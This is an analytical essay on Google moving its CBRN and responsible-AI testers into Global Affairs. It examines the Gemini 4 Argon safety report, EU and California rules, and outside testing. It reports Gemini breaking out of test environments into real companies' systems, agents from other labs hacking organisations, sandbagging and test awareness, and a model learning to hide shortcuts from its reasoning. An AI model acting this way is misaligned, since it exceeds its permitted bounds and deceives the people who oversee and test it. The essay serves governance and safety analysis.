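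Google has placed responsible-AI reviewers in Global Affairs before. In 2022, an earlier review team called RESIN joined a compliance office that was already part of Global Affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some members feared the change would tilt their reviews towards protecting the company. It also credits RESIN with stopping the release of image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used for deepfakes. Those decisions show that a responsibility team at Google could sometimes prevail over people who wanted to release something, but some may date from before 2022, so they don't prove that reviewers in Global Affairs can stop a launch.

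Most teams did not have to seek RESIN's guidance on the AI Principles, so a developer in a hurry could skip it. CBRN testers are in a stronger position in this important respect, because the Framework requires Google to assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment. But they may not be able to insist on a good assessment. If the developers provide a model late, or one that refuses half the questions, Google can still complete the required assessment and get a reassuring result.

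A company can make its testers independent of its developers and still give them access to the developers' work. A bank's risk officers, for example, may sit on the trading floor and see every trade while reporting to a chief risk officer elsewhere. Google could have kept its testers beside Gemini's developers, given them written rights to models and information, and had them report to an executive with no stake in launches or lobbying. Moving them to Global Affairs removed the conflict of interest over launches but introduced one over lobbying, and employees expected the testers' access to get worse. On the public evidence, moving the testers out of the laboratory is easier to defend than putting them in Global Affairs.

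Internal audit could make up for some of this. An auditor could check when testers received each version of a model, how many attempts they had, and whether the approval came before or after the release. They could also compare the testers' draft conclusions with the final ones. Even without understanding nerve agents, an auditor could notice that "alert threshold reached" became "alert threshold not reached" after a meeting with the product team, and ask what new evidence explains the change. Testers would also have someone to approach if they thought a manager had softened their findings.

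Auditors would be much less useful for judging the science. They could confirm that fifteen experts spent a day with the model, but could not easily tell whether those were the right experts or whether another day would have produced a usable recipe. A clean audit might therefore make people too confident in the tests. Auditors also get their independence from direct access to the board, and few board members could assess a dispute about virology without help. The Framework's governance section names no team, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google's internal auditors examine these tests.

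### Promises and personal trust

Other disputes that year had made some employees less willing to rely on Google's assurances. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior Google DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on Google DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned over the deal in June.

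In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that powerful people and institutions failed to keep their promises about AI ethics under pressure. He had tried to win over individual leaders, including Dean, and objects to building such an important technology on "personal trust". His complaint concerned military contracts, and he did not work on the AI responsibility team, but relying on personal trust also weakens testing. If developers share models with testers because a respected leader expects them to, the arrangement lasts only while that leader is in charge. Within about two months of Turner's resignation, Dean was leaving and Hassabis had given up daily control of the laboratory.

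Employees who think a promise has failed may also have trouble telling anyone outside. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they can say publicly. Google has good reasons to keep some findings secret, but a tester might risk losing their job or being sued for describing a late checkpoint or an overruled objection, even if the description gave an attacker nothing useful.

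## From September 2026: Gemini 4 and the tests made after the move

Google DeepMind lists four Gemini model cards dated between mid-September and late November 2026, after the AI responsibility team was due to move. Three cover audio models, the image model Nano Banana 2.1, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The fourth covers Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of a new generation, and this card is the best available evidence of how Google has tested for weapons risks since the transfer.

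It is still imperfect evidence, because Google announced Argon less than a month after the transfer was due. Writing attack scenarios, building question sets and finding experts for red teaming takes time, so the specialists probably did much of that work for Argon while they still belonged to the laboratory. If distance from Gemini's developers does weaken the tests, the effect is more likely to show in tests of the next large model, whose testers will have worked from Global Affairs throughout.

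### From announcement to general release

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), posted on 30 September, presented a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Thirteen days later, in another post with that name in its title, Kavukcuoglu opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Digital Journal had reported that a restricted group would get it before the public.

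Google may have treated that early access as a low-risk release, which does not need a full assessment first. Axios reported in July that Google put certain restricted releases in this category. If it did so for Argon, outsiders could have started using the model while testers were still checking it for weapons risks. The rules would have allowed this, and early users can find jailbreaks that a red team misses.

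Google published its safety documents much faster for Gemini 4 Argon than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose CBRN results came out nearly five weeks after release. Argon's model card is dated 13 October, the day of the general release. A separate safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), went up two hours after Kavukcuoglu's launch post. A full safety and security report is dated October 2026.

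In July, Helen King told Axios that Google's evaluations had not found a critical capability level in any model so far. She said this three months before the Argon report, so it can't be taken as a finding on Argon. Google DeepMind's CBRN conclusion for Argon starts on page 31 of the report.

### How the Argon report compares with the one on Gemini 3 Pro

The new report is longer and covers more than the Framework. It has over 90 pages, about 12 of them on CBRN, and opens with a chapter on safeguards. The table compares the report's headings with what Google DeepMind published on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

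| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN levels | Critical level and alert threshold | Separate assessments of the critical and tracked levels |
| Exams on CBRN knowledge | Part of the main evidence | "Additional static evaluations", after both level assessments |
| Elicitation | Detailed for hacking, brief for CBRN | One general section, plus separate ones for hacking and manipulation |
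| Sandbagging and CBRN | Automated checks | A section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance |
| Outside testing | Results by area, testers unnamed | A general section, plus one each for CBRN, hacking and manipulation |
| CBRN safeguards | Rules on what to block, no figures for jailbreaks | Sections on coverage and on resistance to jailbreaks |
| AI research | Judged mainly from RE-Bench | Level assessment, plus a wider review with two stated findings |
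| Misalignment | Exploratory | Part of a long chapter on loss of control |

A heading shows that Google DeepMind addressed a subject, but not how well it did so. The list is still informative because several new headings correspond to gaps in the earlier report.

The critical level for CBRN gets about five pages and the tracked level about one. One page is short, given that Google DeepMind's reasons for ruling out the tracked level for Gemini 3.7 Flash in August were hard to follow. The tracked level has no alert threshold below it, so readers must rely mostly on the written reasoning.

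Google DeepMind seems to rely less on the exams now. The "static evaluations", a term that normally means fixed sets of questions, come after the assessments of both levels, under a heading that begins with "additional". If this placement reflects their importance, the change is sensible, because a high score is no longer a good indicator of danger.

Elicitation for CBRN still gets less space than for hacking and manipulation, which each have their own section on how testers brought out the model's abilities. CBRN shares a general section of about a page, though the details may be in the five pages on the critical level. The most useful detail would be whether the experts worked with a version of Argon that did not refuse dangerous requests.

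The section on test awareness is a useful addition. For the CBRN tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had mentioned only automated checks for sandbagging, and later models became better at recognising when they were being tested.

Each of the three misuse areas now has a section on outside testing. The newsletter thezvi had criticized Google for disclosing so little about the outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro, and argued that Google had no reason to leave the testers unnamed. It called for known testers to confirm the basic facts when a model comes out, even if their full reports took longer. The added sections address this criticism only if readers can use them to identify the testers and question them.

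### Safeguards against misuse

Google DeepMind divides its tests of Argon's misuse safeguards into coverage and adversarial robustness. Coverage presumably means how much of the dangerous material the safeguards catch when someone asks for it plainly, and robustness how well they withstand attempts to get round them. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a filter that stops 98 of 100 plain requests for help with a weapon has excellent coverage, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker if a single jailbreak got all 100 answered.

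The coverage tests include all four kinds of weapon. The robustness section has parts on cybersecurity and "Chemical & Biological Harm", but none on radiological or nuclear harm. Google may have concentrated on the weapons it considers most likely, or the same filters may protect against all four, so that testing two would give some evidence about the others. However, Amazon's researchers found material uplift in their own model only for radiological weapons, and Gemini 3 Pro had come closest to a warning on nuclear questions. Both findings are reasons to test jailbreaks for those weapons separately.

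The chapter on safeguards also covers monitoring and account enforcement after launch, as well as trusted access, including the Fairwind Program. If Google can identify vaccine researchers, for example, it can be stricter with everyone else without making the model useless for biology.

### AI research and loss of control

Version 3.1 merged misalignment with AI research. The Argon report adopts this change, and its chapter on loss of control is more than twice as long as its part on CBRN. Length is a poor measure of effort here because Google can publish most of what it knows about a model that cheats at programming tasks, while a full account of a biological attack scenario would be dangerous to publish.

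In its headings on AI research, Google DeepMind states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". For Gemini 3 Pro, the company had inferred from the model's results on a benchmark of short tasks that acceleration was unlikely. The new finding is closer to what the acceleration level describes because it covers the research process as a whole.

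The two findings are compatible. Suppose programming takes 40 days of a 100-day research project and AI makes the programming four times as fast. Programming then takes 10 days and the project takes 70, so the project runs about 1.4 times as fast. Whether that would be "significant" is a matter of judgement, but a company that ran its projects at that speed for several years would get far ahead of one that did not.

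Google DeepMind spends about four pages on the tracked level for stealth and awareness and two on the critical levels in the same chapter, whereas the CBRN part gives more space to the critical levels. The focus on the tracked level suits the evidence, since awareness had been improving with each model while stealth had not. Google DeepMind also spends about three pages on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, so outsiders who disagree with the conclusion can at least look for the assumption they reject.

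A mistake in training could undermine this kind of assessment without anyone noticing. If developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty accidentally also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning, the model might learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts while still taking them.

Such a mistake would also matter for the weapons tests if testers looked for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning. They could read hundreds of clean transcripts and still be wrong about what the model was doing. They would have to know about the mistake to judge the transcripts properly, and the developers would probably find it first. Employees feared that the AI responsibility team would be slower to get this sort of information from another division.

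### Gemini inside real companies' systems

In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express reported that three companies were affected (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Hacking tests are supposed to use simulated targets. A model can reach a real company only if its test environment connects to the outside and the model either mistakes the real system for part of the exercise or continues anyway. Testers have a reason to allow some connection, since a model cut off from the internet may seem less capable than it is. In the skill challenges for Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, the model could search the web because a real attacker would. Testers can reduce the danger by giving the model a read-only tool for the web, limiting its other traffic to a short list of addresses, and automatically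 stopping a run when the model strays outside the exercise.

The incident also matters for judging how dangerous the model is. Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of 13 simulated attacks from start to finish, which was part of the argument that it was below the critical level. Getting into a real company may be easier than the simulations if the company had left a system unsecured, or harder because real defenders were watching. The next assessment of the critical level for hacking should include the incident because it is evidence about real defences, which the simulations can only imitate.

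Google disclosed the incident in the same month as the transfer, but the timing is not evidence that the two are connected, since a company may take weeks or months to find and investigate such an event. The transfer could make a repeat harder to prevent, because if people in Global Affairs run tests on Google DeepMind's computers, two divisions share responsibility for the boundary between the test and the internet, and each may assume that the other has checked it.

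The Argon report has two sections in which Google could address this kind of failure. One covers monitoring and prevention as part of AI control, the measures that limit what a model can do even if it works against its developers. The other covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach", and breaking into a real company to complete an exercise is overreach even if the model didn't intend any harm.

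### What the signatures show

Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed the October safety post, the first major one after Helen King's team left the laboratory. King had co-written the May 2024 post that introduced the first Framework, with Dragan and Allan Dafoe, and the September 2025 post on the third version, with Four Flynn and Dragan. Her absence from the October byline might suggest that her team no longer had much to do with the work.

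The byline is not enough to support that conclusion. Flynn's name is missing too, and no published account has him moving to Global Affairs. Dafoe's name was on the first post but not the 2025 one, which came out a year before the transfer. The earlier two posts also introduced a company policy, which King helped to lead, whereas the October post is about a single model that Google was promoting for cyber defence. Popa was a natural choice for that post, having written with Flynn about Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber earlier in the year.

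Besides, the people who sign a company post present the work, but they may have run few or none of the tests. King's group could have done every CBRN test on Argon and given the results to Dragan and Popa to summarise, or it could have done none. The Argon report is arranged by risk and by step of the Framework rather than by team, so its structure doesn't settle the question. A list of contributors with their divisions would, and so would the name of the body that accepted the remaining risk.

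### A nuclear expert for Google DeepMind

A job listing gives better evidence, though it can be read in more than one way. *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026), published on 20 October, about six weeks after the transfer, described a vacancy at Google DeepMind for a nuclear specialist. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics had reported it earlier. The job is in a "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and high-yield Explosives team", which the listing places inside Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI). The chemist's job was also in ReDI, which was probably all or part of the AI responsibility team.

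The specialist would evaluate how much frontier models could help with the spread of fission, fusion and thermonuclear weapons, and with related physics such as the behaviour of very hot, dense matter. Candidates need a doctorate in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent experience. They must also have worked with a US government laboratory and know policy areas such as arms control and the upkeep of nuclear stockpiles. The salary is $174,000 to $252,000, with a 15% bonus.

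The work has to be "demonstrably unclassified and non-export controlled", and Google wants someone who can do this by "developing dual use science proxies for weapons topics". Much of what a tester would like to ask about nuclear weapons is secret, so the tester could not lawfully put it in an exam or check the model's answer. A proxy is a question about open science that draws on similar knowledge. For example, a tester might ask about a laser fusion experiment instead of a warhead part that involves some of the same physics. That would explain why Google would like candidates who have worked at large laser facilities.

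Proxies make the tests possible but harder to interpret. A model might do well on fusion experiments because physicists have published thousands of papers about them, yet lack the secret details that a weapon depends on. Or it might do badly on the proxy but still be able to provide something useful that the proxy missed. Someone who has worked in a government weapons laboratory can better judge how closely a proxy matches weapons knowledge, and few such people would otherwise work at a technology company.

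The job also goes beyond the Framework's main CBRN threshold, which covers people with low to medium resources. No amount of help from a chatbot would let them build a thermonuclear weapon, which takes the resources of a state. Explosives are not one of the Framework's four kinds of weapon. Google therefore seems to want its specialists to study some dangers that would not count towards the Framework's critical level.

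Several explanations could reconcile the listing with reports that the CBRN testers moved. Google may have left some or all of the weapons specialists in the laboratory, in which case the press accounts of the team's work were too simple. It may have moved them and begun building a group to replace them. Or the listing may be out of date about where the team belongs, because someone wrote or approved it before September and nobody updated it.

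The wording of the listing is some evidence that the group is not new, because it refers to a specialised team within ReDI as though both already existed. A company that had just lost its weapons testers would more likely start by hiring someone to lead their replacements. A single vacancy would also fit an established team that is growing or has lost a member.

It is harder to tell whether the team stayed or the job description is out of date. Recruiters often reuse text, and a job can take months to go from approval to advertisement. The Google DeepMind name also doesn't prove that the successful candidate will report to Kavukcuoglu. In July, before the move, Axios gave Owen Larter's title as Google DeepMind's senior director of frontier AI policy and global affairs, so policy work was already being done under the laboratory's name. A team that now answers to Kent Walker might keep advertising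 under that name because physicists have heard of DeepMind and are less likely to look for jobs in a policy division.

Google probably kept recruiting for the same weapons-testing team under the same name, though it is unclear who the team's managers now report to. That would mean Google still wanted this expertise after the reorganisation and was willing to pay for it.

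## What laws and outside testers can check

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to Google as a company, so it has to assess Gemini's dangers and report on them whether its testers answer to Koray Kavukcuoglu or to Kent Walker. European regulators also receive documents that the public does not. Those documents could show that testers had lost access to Gemini, but are less likely to show a loss of independence.

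### What the European code gives testers

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Google among the signatories. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting give Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a model these duties cover.

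The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These closely match the areas in Google's Framework. Unlike the Framework, the code also covers what testers need. Evaluation teams must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge", so a team assessing nerve agent risks should include a chemist as well as AI engineers. A doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field would count as evidence of this expertise.

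Signatories must give these teams "adequate access to the model". Where appropriate, this includes the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as one that does not refuse dangerous requests. Signatories must also provide relevant information about training data and past results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers' help in finding refusals "which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". These requirements cover most of what the AI responsibility team could have lost in the move, but the only assurance in the press accounts was about computing power.

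Under the code, testers need enough time to design or adapt their tests, run them and analyse the results, and "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". That figure is an example, not a strict minimum, so Google could argue that repeating an existing test takes less time. It is also unclear whether all 20 days must be spent on the version that Google releases, or whether work on earlier checkpoints counts.

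Google could put such terms in its own Framework. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based on the code, with sections on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources.

### Who must be responsible

The code also requires signatories to allocate responsibility for risk "across all levels of the organisation". Google uses almost the same words in the Framework's short governance section, which suggests it wrote the section with the code in mind. But the code then describes an arrangement that signatories can adopt to be presumed compliant.

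Under that arrangement, a board committee or another independent body oversees risk management. Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive supports and monitors them, and "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may produce the risk. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance to the board. The arrangement resembles the three lines of defence that banks use.

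Kavukcuoglu could not be the monitoring executive under this arrangement, because he runs both research and product development for Gemini. Walker could hold that role if he belongs to Google's executive management in the sense the code uses. The transfer may therefore have brought Google closer to the code's model. It came weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but there is no evidence that Google moved the team for this reason. Google may also have given the monitoring role to someone outside the laboratory long before the move.

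The rule would not prevent the conflict that Global Affairs creates, because it separates the monitoring executive from research and product development but not from lobbying. A separate passage on risk culture lists "sufficient independence of staff involved in systemic risk assessment" as one sign of a healthy company. Because this is only an example in a list, it would be hard to enforce against a manager who asked a tester to reconsider the word "actionable".

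### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of the framework's approval. The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk, and the company must keep that description up to date. If Google's confidential version places the testers in Google DeepMind, Google should have updated it after the transfer. If that version is as vague as the public one, Google could have moved the team without revising it.

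For each new model, signatories also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Google's must include "a description of the access and other resources provided to" its internal evaluation teams. This is the provision in the code most likely to reveal a loss of access. The report must also explain how the company decided to release the model, how testers elicited its abilities, and how its scores compare with those of people where such a comparison applies. Reed and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked human baselines and full details of elicitation.

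Google must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the office can form its own view. If 2 of 100 conversations in a red-team exercise were alarming and a manager softened the conclusion, five random samples would have only about a 10% chance of including either one. Google would also have to send any conversation that "materially" informed its understanding of the risk, but Google decides which ones did. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, though it would need a reason to suspect something.

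The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it receives an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the release but need not describe the testers' access.

The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon was probably written partly to serve as such a summary, since its title, "Safety & Security Report", is nearly the same as the code's name for these reports. The AI Office may therefore know how long the testers had access to Argon even if the public does not.

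### Enforcement by December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. However, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

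The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked how much access companies gave to outside evaluators and what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients, but she said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Google did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had received one.

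These questions were about outside evaluators. A regulator would have to ask separately whether Google's own testers had lost access, or closely read the relevant part of a Model Report to find out.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Because the AI Act exempts research, legal experts doubted that it covered incidents during testing. That objection would be weak if Google released a model to the public after inadequate tests.

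The AI Office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. A team of 36 can read Model Reports from a handful of companies, but it would struggle to repeat many of the tests. The signatories of an open letter, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

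The Commission has drafted procedural rules that would restart the five-year limit on fines after any of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. Under these rules, Google could be fined for a rushed assessment long after it had replaced the model.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly requires large developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Google easily meets the revenue test, but outsiders would need figures from Google to tell whether a particular Gemini model meets the computing test.

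California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This gives legal force to promises that Google could otherwise break with little consequence beyond embarrassment. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, so the promises can still be vague.

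The framework must describe how the developer approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of its procedures. Google's three sentences on governance arguably do this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Moving the testers would not by itself require this, because Google's published Framework does not name them.

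The law sets a numerical threshold for harm, which Google's Framework does not. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One way for a model to contribute is by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition excludes information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is close to the baseline in Google's red teaming, and it raises the same question of whether an attacker could have found the information in practice.

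A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A model card can serve as the report. These provisions do not require Google to disclose how long its own testers had the model or which version they tested. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger public safety, but must keep the full text for five years.

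Developers may not make "a materially false or misleading statement" about how they carry out their framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Google could break this rule by writing that testers had examined the final model when they had seen only an earlier checkpoint. Leaving out the number of days of testing would be much harder to challenge. The state's Attorney General enforces the law. Lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. The publicity would probably hurt Google more than the fine.

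Whistleblower protection may be more useful for revealing a problem inside the company. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. Employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

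A tester who feared that a model delivered late could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify for whistleblower protection, but one who had only noticed that deliveries were getting later might not, because Google's Framework sets no deadline for them. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection, which could exclude specialists whom Google hires for a single red-team exercise. It is uncertain how far a California law would help staff in London, where employees had complained about legal limits on what they could say. Those staff could try the whistleblower tool that the AI Office launched in 2026.

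### Outside testers of Gemini

Outside testers can check a company's conclusions without relying on its account of its methods. The European code requires companies to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" and to give them access, information and time on the same terms as internal teams. A company may do without them if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. It must then justify that decision to the AI Office.

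The code sets a stricter standard for exempting similar models than Google applies under its Framework. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about 1.5 times as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of machine-learning engineering. If Google treated Flash as a separate model under the code, the company would have had trouble claiming the exemption for loss of control, which includes the risk that AI systems create or improve other AI systems.

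In practice, outside testers' access to Gemini has varied. Some had several weeks to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version they tested came six weeks after the first public release. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with only interim results from outside testers, and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't mention any outside CBRN tests. If there were none, Google should have told the AI Office why.

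Google also uses private evaluators, such as Apollo Research. Under the code, an independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. An ordinary fee does not necessarily create dependence, but a small firm that earns most of its income from Google would find it harder to publish an unfavorable finding. The Future of Life Institute (2025) used the code's rules on outside evaluators to compare how companies tested models before release, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's example. Google released that model before the code existed, so the comparison is better evidence of how Google tests its models than of whether it complies with the code.

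The British government's AI Security Institute does not depend on Google for money. Since late 2023 it has tested several companies' models before release, and it has begun joint testing with its American counterpart. The institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did, and Google has not disclosed how long the institute had the model or whether it could use a version that does not refuse requests. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro does not name the testers, so it is unclear whether a government institute in Britain or the United States took part.

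Government testers could be especially valuable for nuclear risks. Google's specialists have to work with unclassified proxies, but a government can ask people with security clearance whether an answer reveals something important. The results might be too sensitive to publish, in which case the public would have to trust the institute instead of Google.

The code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A researcher could therefore publish something that Google's testers had missed, although people would already be using the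 model.

### A model that arrives too late

Suppose Google plans to launch a new frontier model on Monday 1 March 2027. The testers would need the release version by 1 February to have 20 business days with it. The developers replace the last stage of training, nobody tells the testers, and the new version reaches them on Friday 19 February, which leaves six business days. They run the automated exams, complete two of the six planned red-team scenarios, and rely on results from an earlier checkpoint for the other four. They report that the model is below the critical level, and Google releases it on time, even though it would have given usable instructions for an attack in one of the four scenarios they didn't run on the new version.

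| Check | What it could reveal | Who would learn of it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's release review | The late delivery, if testers raise it | Google's reviewers | From 19 February |
| A whistleblower | The late delivery and the skipped scenarios | Google's anonymous channel, the Attorney General or the AI Office | From 19 February |
| Transparency report under SB 53 | The conclusion, and how far outsiders took part | The public | 1 March |
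| Model Report under the EU code | The six days, if Google describes them clearly | The AI Office | 1 March, or 22 March with a delay |
| Outside evaluators | The dangerous ability, if they test the right scenario | Google and the AI Office, and the public if they publish | Before launch or months later |
| A request for Google's records | Dates, test results and key decisions | The AI Office | Whenever it asks |

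Only Google's own review, a whistleblower or an outside evaluator could warn of a problem before the launch. The review might fail because the Framework requires a completed assessment, and the testers have completed one. An outside evaluator who had received the same earlier checkpoint would also miss any later changes to the model. The only remaining check would be a tester willing to object, first inside the company and then perhaps to a regulator, without a written deadline to cite.

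The Model Report is the best formal check, but its value depends on how Google describes the testing team's access to the model. If Google writes that the team had six business days with the release version, an official can compare that with the code's 20 and ask why it was shorter. If Google writes that the team "had access to successive versions over four months", the statement may be true, but an official could hardly tell that the team had too little time with the release version. The AI Office could prevent this by asking every company for the date testers received the release version and a list of the tests they ran on it.

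If an official spotted the problem on 22 March, the AI Office would probably begin with a discussion or a request for information. It could then demand access to the model and order further safeguards. By that point the model would have been public for at least three weeks. California's Attorney General would have a case if Google had claimed that all six scenarios covered the final version, but probably not if the transparency report had only given the testers' conclusion.
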